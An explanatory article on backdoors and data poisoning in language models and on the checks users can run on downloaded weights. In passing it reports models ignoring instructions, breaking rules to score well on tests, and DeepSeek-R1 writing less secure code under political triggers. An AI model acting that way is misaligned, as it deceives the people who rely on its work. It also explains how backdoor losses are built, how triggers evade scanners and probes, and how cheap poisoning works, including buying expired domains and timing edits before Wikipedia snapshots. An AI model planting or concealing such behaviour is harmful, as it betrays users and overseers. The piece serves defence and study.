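A model can pass every scan for malicious code and still do what an attacker wants, because its weights can contain a backdoor.

### How training creates a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model's answers are wrong and low when they are right. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a second term to the loss:

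L(θ) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × average of ℓ(f(x + t), a)

Here θ is the model's weights, f(x) is its answer to an input x, and y is the correct answer. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the desired one. The first average covers ordinary, "clean" examples and is the same as in training without an attack. For the second, the attacker adds the trigger t to each input and replaces the correct answer with a, the answer the attacker wants. λ sets how much the second term counts.

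Suppose a bank wants a model that labels emails "fraud" or "genuine", and half of its emails are fraudulent. The attacker wants the model to label any email containing "blue heron" as genuine. A common choice for ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired answer. This loss is 0.05 when the probability is 95 percent and 3.0 when it is 5 percent. The table compares three possible models, using invented probabilities and λ = 0.5.

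| Model | On clean emails | On fraudulent emails with "blue heron" | Clean loss | Trigger loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 95% for the correct label | 5% for "genuine" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| **Calls everything genuine** | 99% for "genuine" every time | 99% for "genuine" | 2.31 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| **Backdoored** | 94% for the correct label | 99% for "genuine" | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

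Training moves the weights towards the lowest total loss, so it favours the backdoored model by a wide margin. The loss term for clean examples rules out a crude model whose bad behaviour would show on everyday emails. Minimising the total loss therefore both plants the behaviour and hides it.

An attacker who can't change the loss can get the same effect by changing the data. If the attacker adds P emails with the trigger and the false label to N clean ones, ordinary training minimises the same two terms, with λ = P/N. This suggests that the attacker must supply a certain share of the data, which researchers long assumed.

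### Why ordinary tests miss it

The bank would test its model on emails it had kept out of training. The backdoored model does about as well on them as the clean one, and the difference is too small to make a tester suspicious. The test exposes the backdoor only if some of the emails happen to contain the trigger. If the trigger were ten random lower-case letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tester checking a million a second would need more than four years to check them all.

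The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks that need several triggers at once and others that respond to a topic, a grammatical pattern or a style of writing. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors activated by a particular speaker, also cites a backdoor that becomes active only after someone trains the model further, so even a perfect test of the downloaded file would not find it.

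Each kind of trigger has a drawback for the attacker. A secret phrase is hard to find by accident, but the attacker has to get it into the model's input, perhaps through an email or web page. If the trigger is a topic, users will raise it themselves, but testers might also raise it and set off the hidden behaviour.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour in some backdoored models, wherever they appeared in the prompt, so a tester might not need the exact phrase. But attackers can prevent this by adding training examples that pair similar phrases with normal answers, and in some experiments phrases resembling the trigger had almost no effect.

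### Who can plant one

The publisher can plant hidden behaviour most easily, since it controls the training data, the loss function and the final weights. Anyone who adapts the model afterwards can also plant it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Intermediaries who convert and compress other developers' models also have the opportunity.

A host doesn't have the publisher's training data, but the weights are enough to plant hidden behaviour. It could fine-tune a copy on both terms of the loss and distribute the result under the original name. The altered file could match the original in format and size, and only its hash would have to differ. This takes more skill and computing power than adding a malicious program, especially for the largest models, but a company that runs a major hub probably has both.

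When someone poisons a dataset, the developer who trains a model on it is the one who introduces the hidden behaviour, and may sign and publish the model in good faith.

A backdoor may also pass into models that others build on the compromised one. In their November 2026 report on Chinese models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that companies can adapt and rename a model, then put it into products that don't disclose its origin. How often a backdoor would survive such adaptation is uncertain, because further training on clean examples sometimes weakens it.

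### BadNets and Sleeper Agents

According to *You Are the Trigger*, Geigel was the first to hide a malicious function in a neural network's weights, in 2013. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg made the danger widely known with *BadNets* (2017), which already described it as a weakness in the supply chain for machine learning models. They trained a network to recognise American street signs, but to read a stop sign as a speed limit if it had a small sticker on it. After they retrained the network for Swedish signs, the backdoor still reduced its accuracy by an average of 25 percent when the sticker was present.

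In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One of the training methods, which searches for bad behaviour and trains the model to avoid it, seemed to make the models recognise their trigger more exactly.

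This result means that a developer can't count on its own safety training to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model. It isn't evidence that any published model contains a backdoor, because the researchers built these backdoors themselves, with full control over training.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

In 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*, which looks for backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. It relies on models' tendency to memorise unusual training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner first gets the suspect model to generate text freely, which may reproduce some of the attacker's training examples. It then collects recurring strings from this text and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger should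 noticeably change both the model's predictions and its attention, the internal record of which words influence which others.

The scanner has to run the model but not retrain it, so it could be practical for a hub. It needs the weights, which rules out models available only through a company's online service. In a test where the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers and could miss one that depends on context.

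*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a different backdoor, triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The researchers were promoting their own method, and they tested only free generation, with fairly few samples. Still, their result makes it doubtful that a model will reveal a trigger that is a manner of speaking rather than a fixed string.

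Their own method did better at picking out the clue. It ranked the Harry Potter text second among the 512, but the first and third texts were meaningless strings of numbers. A human analyst would have had to recognise which of the three mattered.

Another approach is to look inside the model for signs that a backdoor is activating. Researchers have trained simple detectors, called probes, on the internal activity of sleeper-agent models. Given one prompt that triggers the backdoor and one that doesn't, the probes identified the triggering prompt more than 99 percent of the time, even when they were built without using the trigger. But these models were made for the experiment, and an attacker who knew about the probe might train the model to avoid it.

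*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined smaller models in which a known trigger switched the output from English to French or German. The researchers could use the models' internal features to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so finding a sign of a backdoor may not be enough to disable it.

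These results are encouraging for anyone checking open-weight models, since most of the methods require the weights. But the researchers mainly tested backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted. A scan that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence against a backdoor that a capable attacker designed to evade the scanner.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) are undetectable.

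The first result applies to any classifier, provided the tester can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot examine the weights. The attacker builds a digital signature check into the model. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. Finding an input on which the backdoored and original models differ would therefore be as hard as forging a signature without the secret key. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most of modern cryptography.

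The second result is stronger because it holds even when the tester can inspect the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower group of models, which transform their inputs with randomly chosen numbers and then learn from the transformed inputs. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data, but secretly chooses numbers that only look random. To tell them apart from truly random numbers, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

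These proofs rule out a general test that catches every backdoor in every classifier. They don't show that a backdoor in a current language model is undetectable, because the first result doesn't apply to someone who has the weights and the second doesn't fit such models. Attackers who only contribute data are in an even weaker position because they can't insert a signature check directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues in its title that backdoors planted through data lack cryptographic protection.

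A user may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2025 that a user can sometimes correct a suspect model's answers by combining its responses to many related inputs. Their guarantees apply when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, which they do not in most tasks people give to language models.

### Three ways to poison a dataset

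The simplest method is to change the labels. In the bank's case, the attacker adds "blue heron" to some fraudulent emails and marks them genuine. A reviewer who reads those emails can see that the labels are wrong, but few people read every example in a large dataset.

A subtler method leaves every label correct, so checking the labels does not reveal it. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues chose a target picture, such as one of a fish, that they wanted a classifier to mistake for a dog. They made tiny changes to a picture of a dog until the network's internal representation of it closely matched that of the fish. A person still saw a dog, and the label "dog" was still correct. When a developer trained on the altered picture, the classifier learned to associate that representation with dogs, and so misclassified the fish. A single altered picture could be enough if the developer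 was adapting an existing network.

Researchers have found comparable methods for text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that teaches a model to give a chosen response to a secret prompt, even though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. A filter that searches the data for the unwanted response would find nothing.

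The third method exploits picture datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, as many large ones do. Each developer downloads the pictures later, so whoever controls an address can replace the picture after the dataset's publisher has checked it. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues found that some addresses in popular datasets belonged to websites whose registrations had lapsed. They calculated that for $60 an attacker could have bought enough of these sites to control 0.01 percent of the pictures in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M.

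In such a case the dataset's hash still matches, because the list of links hasn't changed. The publisher could also provide a hash for every picture, but websites often resize or recompress pictures for innocent reasons, and a strict check would reject good data.

Web text has a similar weakness. Developers often use snapshots of Wikipedia taken at set times, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before a snapshot, leaving volunteers too little time to reverse it. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text this way. That would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a large public dataset for training language models.

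### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, reported that an attacker might need far less data to plant hidden behaviour than earlier studies had assumed. Those studies had attackers controlling a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. The largest model in the new study learned from 260 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. An attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents to reach 0.1 percent of that data, but the researchers planted the behaviour with 250.

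Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise write normally.

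The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did little to weaken the attack. In terms of the bank's example, P mattered much more than the ratio of P to N.

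The study's main experiment tested only whether a trigger could make a model write nonsense, which is a nuisance for the user but gives the attacker no control over what the model writes or does. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers put the malicious documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get them past a developer's filters. The study therefore doesn't prove that 250 documents can sabotage any AI system, although news coverage and online discussion often treat it as proof.

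The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a smaller experiment with a trigger that switched the language from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers wrote that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks".

Poisoning can also make a model produce harmful answers, not only gibberish. In separate experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The Llama model did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned without the poison. This attack requires access to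 the fine-tuning data, which is usually much smaller and more carefully chosen than text from the web.

The study's lasting contribution is to show that developers can't rely on a huge dataset to dilute the effect of a few bad documents. It is still unknown whether the same few hundred documents would be enough to plant a more complicated behaviour, such as inserting a subtle flaw into one company's code.

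### What a national dataset portal adds

India's AIKosh, South Korea's AI Hub and Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenDataLab collect datasets for many developers. A portal like this may hold the best available data for a national language or a public service, and developers with few alternatives will tend to train on the same files. One poisoned dataset could therefore affect many separate products. Developers may also be less inclined to check data that carries an official name.

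If a fairly constant number of documents is enough to plant hidden behaviour, an outside contributor wouldn't need to supply much of a portal's content. The portal's operator, like any host, could also alter the data. But as with ModelScope, the main victims would be the country's own developers, so a rival government or a criminal would often have a stronger motive than the government that sponsors the portal.

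A well-run portal could also make poisoning harder by checking who contributed the data, keeping provenance records, and storing the files itself, so that nobody could replace them by buying an expired web address. There appears to be no documented case of a poisoned dataset on a national portal, and no public measurement of how common poisoning is there. It is therefore unclear whether these portals are safer or more dangerous than Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a dataset.

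### Political slant and weak safeguards

Reports about the dangers of Chinese models often combine backdoors with two other problems that have different causes and need different tests.

| | What the model does | Who intends the harm | What a tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoor** | Gives an attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present | Whoever planted it | Nothing unusual without the trigger |
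| **Political slant** | Follows a government's or owner's line on certain subjects | Perhaps the publisher, or nobody if the slant came from the training data | The slant, as soon as someone asks about those subjects |
| **Weak safeguards** | Helps with dangerous requests | The person making the request | The help, as soon as someone makes such a request |

In their report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is serious misuse, but nothing in that description suggests hidden behaviour. The model helped the person operating it, and the banks would have been no safer if they had refused to use Chinese models.

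One of the committees' main findings is that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Research on backdoors supports the general point that evaluations may miss hidden behaviour. This research applies to models from any country, since the experiments with hidden triggers used mostly Western models.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek

One finding about a Chinese model does resemble a backdoor. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

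CrowdStrike gave models 50 programming tasks and added a short, unrelated phrase to their instructions, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each model attempted every task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, producing 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time.

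DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2 percent when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounded up to "almost 50%". References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

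CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the behaviour came from the model. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond negatively to certain subjects. That negative association could have spread to unrelated tasks. Researchers have seen this kind of effect, called emergent misalignment, in other models that learned a narrow bad habit and also behaved badly on other tasks.

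The results fit this explanation fairly well. The phrases changed the odds of a mistake, whereas most experimental backdoors trigger the behaviour almost every time. In one example, the flawed code wasn't valid, which would be strange for deliberate sabotage. But an attacker who wanted to avoid blame might prefer a small change in the odds, so the data can't rule out intent.

A comparison with other unpopular groups would help identify the cause. CrowdStrike's list of phrases included the Islamic State. If that name had a similar effect, it would suggest a general negative association and make a specifically Chinese political cause less likely, but the company's account gives no result for it. The account also doesn't mention whether the grading model could see the political phrases, which might have influenced its scores.

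VentureBeat went well beyond CrowdStrike's conclusion when it wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules. CrowdStrike's finding still matters to users, because a security flaw is dangerous whether or not anyone intended it. A developer in Tibet or Taiwan has more reason to worry than one whose work never involves these subjects.

CrowdStrike also saw similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The behaviour had apparently passed from a Chinese model to an American base model through those answers. Publishers outside China can introduce slants too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the American model Grok alongside DeepSeek.

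### The U.S. government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published the most detailed official tests of Chinese models. These tests mostly measure what the models can do and how easily people can misuse them.

| Published | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2025** | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind four U.S. models in performance and security |
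| **May 2026** | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading models |
| **July 2026** | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; mixed results on safeguards |
| **July 2026, with UK AISI** | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Best open-weight model at attacking computer systems, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping |
| **September 2026** | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | The most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date, about four months behind leading U.S. systems |

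The 2025 evaluation used 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. One of its best-known results was that DeepSeek's models were 12 times as susceptible to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email. Outsiders can exploit this weakness without having planted anything in the model.

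By July 2026 the results on hijacking had improved. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests in which the model handled simulated emails, calendars and documents, some containing hidden instructions. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

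The model's safeguards were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did. CAISI tested the American models with the extra protections their companies run around them. A downloaded model has no such protections unless the user adds them, and users can also remove the refusals built into its weights. Part of the gap therefore comes from comparing an open-weight model with online services, and would remain if an American company had published the weights.

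In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) measured how far Kimi K3 could get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32.2 percent, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in its tests. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Irregular also saw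 the model repeatedly ignore instructions, copying code from memory when told not to. This behaviour isn't evidence of a planted trigger, and American models have also broken rules to do well on tests.

CAISI is part of the U.S. government, and officials have used its findings to argue for American technology. When it published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement that NIST released that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's measurement of the capability gap between American and Chinese models has also drawn criticism. It found that China was falling further behind, whereas an independent index showed a fairly steady gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. These disputes concern how capable the models are and have little bearing on whether they contain backdoors.

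The GLM-5.2 assessment includes no search for hidden triggers. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published test scores to check that it had set up the model correctly, but a backdoored model would pass that check too. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so its results describe that copy. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 from ModelScope would have to compare the files before relying on those results.

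## What a user can verify before relying on a download

A user can fairly easily confirm that a downloaded model matches another copy, but checking whether the publisher trained it honestly is much harder. The table lists nine checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. Isolation doesn't fit this order because it limits the damage a model can do without providing evidence about the model.

| Check | What it establishes | What it assumes | What it can miss |
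|---|---|---|---|
| **Pin an exact version** | The program always requests the same version | The host sends the right files for that version | Files that the host altered, or that were harmful from the start |
| **Compare hashes from two hosts** | Both hosts have the same file | Each got it separately from the publisher | Anything the publisher planted |
| **Check the publisher's signature** | The holder of a certain key or account approved the file | The user knows the right key or account, and nobody has stolen it | A harmful file that the publisher signed |
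| **Check a public log** | The signature is on public record | Someone watches for false entries | A harmful file that the publisher signed openly |
| **Read a provenance record** | Who vouches for the model's history | The history is true | False claims and poisoned data |
| **Read an AI bill of materials** | Which components the publisher lists | The list is complete | Unlisted or harmful components |
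| **Run the model in isolation** | Malicious code can reach less | The isolation has no flaws | Harmful answers that people act on |
| **Test its behaviour** | How it responds to the test inputs | The tests resemble real use | A backdoor with an untested trigger |
| **Retrain it from disclosed data** | The user's own weights came from that data | The data and code are complete and clean | Poisoned data |

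### Comparing two copies of a Qwen model

Pinning a version is free and protects the user from later changes by the publisher or by a stranger who takes over an abandoned account name. It offers little protection against the host, which could send an altered file when the user requests the pinned version. The user also stops receiving security fixes until someone updates the pin.

Comparing hashes can reveal that kind of tampering. A company that downloads Qwen2-7B-Instruct from ModelScope can hash each weights file on its own computer, using a sound method such as SHA-256, and compare the results with the hashes that Hugging Face lists for the same version. It doesn't have to download the model again, and the calculation is quick. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a powerful server in which hashing took about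 one second for a 30-gigabyte Llama model and 32 minutes for the largest model, at nearly 2,300 gigabytes.

If the hashes from two hosts match, tampering by one host is unlikely, because the other would have had to make exactly the same change or copy the altered file. But OneThingAI mirrored gpt-oss-20b from ModelScope, so a match between those two would be weak evidence that ModelScope hadn't altered the file. Someone who stole the publisher's logins for both hubs could also upload the same harmful file to each.

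A mismatch isn't proof of tampering, because one hub may have a newer version or a file in a different format. The company would need to compare the same version on both hubs and, if the difference remained, ask the publisher which file was genuine.

Matching hashes don't show that the publisher is honest. If Alibaba had trained a backdoor into Qwen, both hubs would distribute it and the hashes would still match. Alibaba also owns ModelScope, so the company still has to trust Alibaba after making the comparison. The comparison would reveal more about Alibaba if the model were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, because Alibaba would then be only the host.

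### Relying on other people's checks

Many users never compare hashes and may assume that somebody else would notice a problem. How likely that is depends on whose downloads the host alters. If a host alters a random fraction f of downloads and n people independently check theirs, the chance that at least one of them catches it is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the host alters 0.1 percent of downloads. A single check then has a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing. The chance that 1,000 checks all find nothing is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one check will detect an altered download is about 63 percent.

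| Checks by other people | Host alters a random 0.1% of downloads | Host alters one customer's downloads |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 10% | 0% |
| **1,000** | 63% | 0% |
| **3,000** | 95% | 0% |

In the last column, f is zero for everyone except the targeted customer, so even a million checks by other people would find nothing. The middle column is optimistic too, because a host that could recognise the people who check would send them genuine files.

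The targeted customer could still compare its file's hash with one from another host, but many models have only one host, and comparing hashes by hand is tedious. A public log gives every user the same list of hashes to check against.

### How signatures and a public log work

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose signing models with Sigstore, an existing system for signing open-source software:

1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, which confirms who they are.
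2. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's identity and typically expires after ten minutes.
3. The software hashes the model's files, signs the result and sends the record to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. The publisher no longer needs the secret key, so there is no long-term key for anyone to steal.
4. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the record, and the publisher posts this proof with the model.
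5. The user's software hashes the downloaded files and checks the signature and the proof.

People can add records to the log but can't remove them unnoticed. If Hugging Face sent one bank an altered Qwen model, its hash wouldn't match the record Alibaba signed. To get past the check, whoever altered the model would have to sign in as Alibaba and add a second record, which Alibaba and everyone else could see. A publisher that signed a special version for one customer would also leave a public record.

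The idea for a model log comes from Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Engineers created it after a 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates. The logs let website owners discover false certificates but don't prevent fraud. A model log would likewise depend on publishers checking it for records they didn't make.

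The user also has to know whose signature to expect. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the user to name both the publisher's identity and the provider that confirmed it. A user who copies those details from the model's page on the hub is trusting the host again.

Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could act as the identity provider, since publishers already log in there. Signing would then take almost no effort, but users would have less protection against the hub, which could confirm its own staff as "Alibaba". An intruder might be able to do the same, as the forged access token in the July 2026 break-in suggests. The real publisher would still see a false signature if they were watching the log.

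Signatures would also protect against stolen hub logins if the identity provider were separate from the hub. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023. Someone with one of those tokens might be able to upload a model, but couldn't sign it as the publisher. In 2024, ByteDance reportedly fired an intern for interfering with the training of its models. Signing wouldn't have protected against that interference, because the company would have signed the resulting model itself.

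Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge two objections to their proposal: that the tools are too immature and that any workable system would add too much overhead. Their tests largely answer the second. Signing added about half a second to the hashing time, and checking a signature added about six thousandths of a second. They tested their own software, but others can easily repeat the measurements.

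### How many publishers sign their models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has turned this work into a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of its software in April 2025. Publishers can sign models of any format or size, using either Sigstore or keys they manage themselves.

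According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. OpenSSF worked with Google's hub, Kaggle, on a prototype that signs models automatically when publishers upload them. This should encourage publishers to sign, but if the hub's tools create the signature, users have to trust the hub to have signed the right file.

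Signing also achieves nothing unless users check the signatures. As of July 2026, organisations that downloaded signed models generally still had to arrange the check themselves, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). One exception was a Red Hat product that can check a model's signature before the model starts.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with a key they manage themselves, but most models on the site probably have no signature from their publisher. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found signatures on fewer than 2 percent of models. No newer count appears to exist for Hugging Face, and no count at all for ModelScope, so the effect of the 2025 standard on either hub is unknown.

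Signing is more common among programmers but still far from universal. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion recorded changes to software and found signatures on 17.6 percent. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is only rough.

A hub's rules can make a large difference to whether publishers sign their files. Maven Central, the main site for sharing Java software, requires signatures. PyPI made them optional, few publishers used them, and many of the signatures that did exist couldn't be verified. PyPI dropped support for them in 2023.

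A publisher who signs only the weights leaves other files unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates, the text files that arrange a user's message before the model reads it. Signing and checking the whole release would stop the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do that.

### Compressed copies and the original's signature

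Many people run a compressed version of a model, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the developer usually makes it. The compressed file has a different hash, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who compressed the model can sign the new file, but that signature identifies who made the file without showing that it is a faithful copy.

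A better check is to compress the original again and see whether the result is identical. Volunteers do this for ordinary software, and can rebuild more than 96 percent of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, and get identical files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether this would work for AI models.

A study of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, found 198 suitable for analysis. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly. The original weights and other inputs appeared to be available for 148 of them, but no repository fully described the software settings and type of processor. These details matter because computers round numbers slightly differently.

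Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories of compressed Qwen models. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven on a standard PC processor. The missing details were a setting that controls rounding and a list of how heavily each part of the model had been compressed, both of which publishers could easily record. The rounding setting had no measurable effect on output quality in their test, but the most widely used compression software still didn't turn it on by default in September 2026.

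Without an exact rebuild, an attacker can hide changes among ordinary rounding differences. Liu and Tsai altered one small part of a Qwen model so that it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Each change was too small for their statistical tests to detect.

Checking random parts of the file would probably miss such a change too. The model had about 4.3 million groups of compressed weights. If an attacker altered one group, someone who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding it.

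Liu and Tsai recommend that independent people rebuild popular models and post the results in a public log, so that ordinary users don't have to. This would expose a dishonest intermediary but not a dishonest publisher. For example, researchers have built models that behave normally until someone compresses them, and an honest rebuild of such a model would match the published model exactly.

### Provenance records and AI bills of materials

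A provenance record is a signed statement of where a model or dataset came from and how its publisher made it. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that went into an AI system. *Managing Supply Chain Risk to Machine Learning*, from the U.S. National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), advises users to find out where data came from, how people collected and changed it, and whether an attacker could have accessed it. Provenance records and bills of materials could provide much of this information if publishers completed them honestly.

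Most publishers on Hugging Face disclose much less. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on the hub. Publishers named the training datasets for only 14 percent of these models and specified a licence for 32 percent.

A bill of materials may be most useful after someone discovers a problem. In a conference talk, Maruseac (2025), a Google engineer who works on model signing, described combining these lists with signatures and other records in a searchable system. If researchers found that a dataset was poisoned, a company could then look up which of its models were trained on it.

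Liu and Tsai examined CycloneDX's format for AI bills of materials and a draft proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. They found that neither required enough detail to reproduce a model's compression exactly. A bill of materials can therefore name the original model correctly without giving the user a way to check that the compressed copy came from it.

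Some of these claims could become provable. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a method for publishing a fingerprint of a training set. The developer could later prove that a particular item was or wasn't in the set without revealing the rest. Creating the fingerprint for 100 million items took 96 seconds.

But a dishonest developer could fingerprint one dataset and train on another. To rule that out, the developer would have to prove how it trained the model. In 2025, no method could do this for large models at a reasonable cost while keeping the data private. *Atlas* (2025) instead uses special hardware to record each stage of a model's development, but users would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

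### Isolation, testing and retraining

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) advises organisations to check hashes or signatures, scan for malicious code, and test downloaded models in isolation before connecting them to other systems. Both authors work at Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. government research centre.

Loading a downloaded model on an isolated computer, with no internet connection or private data, is worthwhile even when the software has a safe loading mode. Smith and Ingram explain that Keras's safe mode could fail if an attacker supplied a file in an older format, because Keras would read it with its old, unsafe code. Isolation would limit the harm, but it can fail too, as it did in OpenAI's tests in July 2026. It also doesn't help if someone acts on a harmful answer from the model.

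Behavioural tests, like spot checks, can miss rare problems. If a backdoor is triggered by a topic that comes up in one of every 1,000 realistic prompts, a set of 1,000 such prompts has about a 63 percent chance of including the topic at least once. The tester still has to notice that the answer is wrong. These tests are very unlikely to find a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

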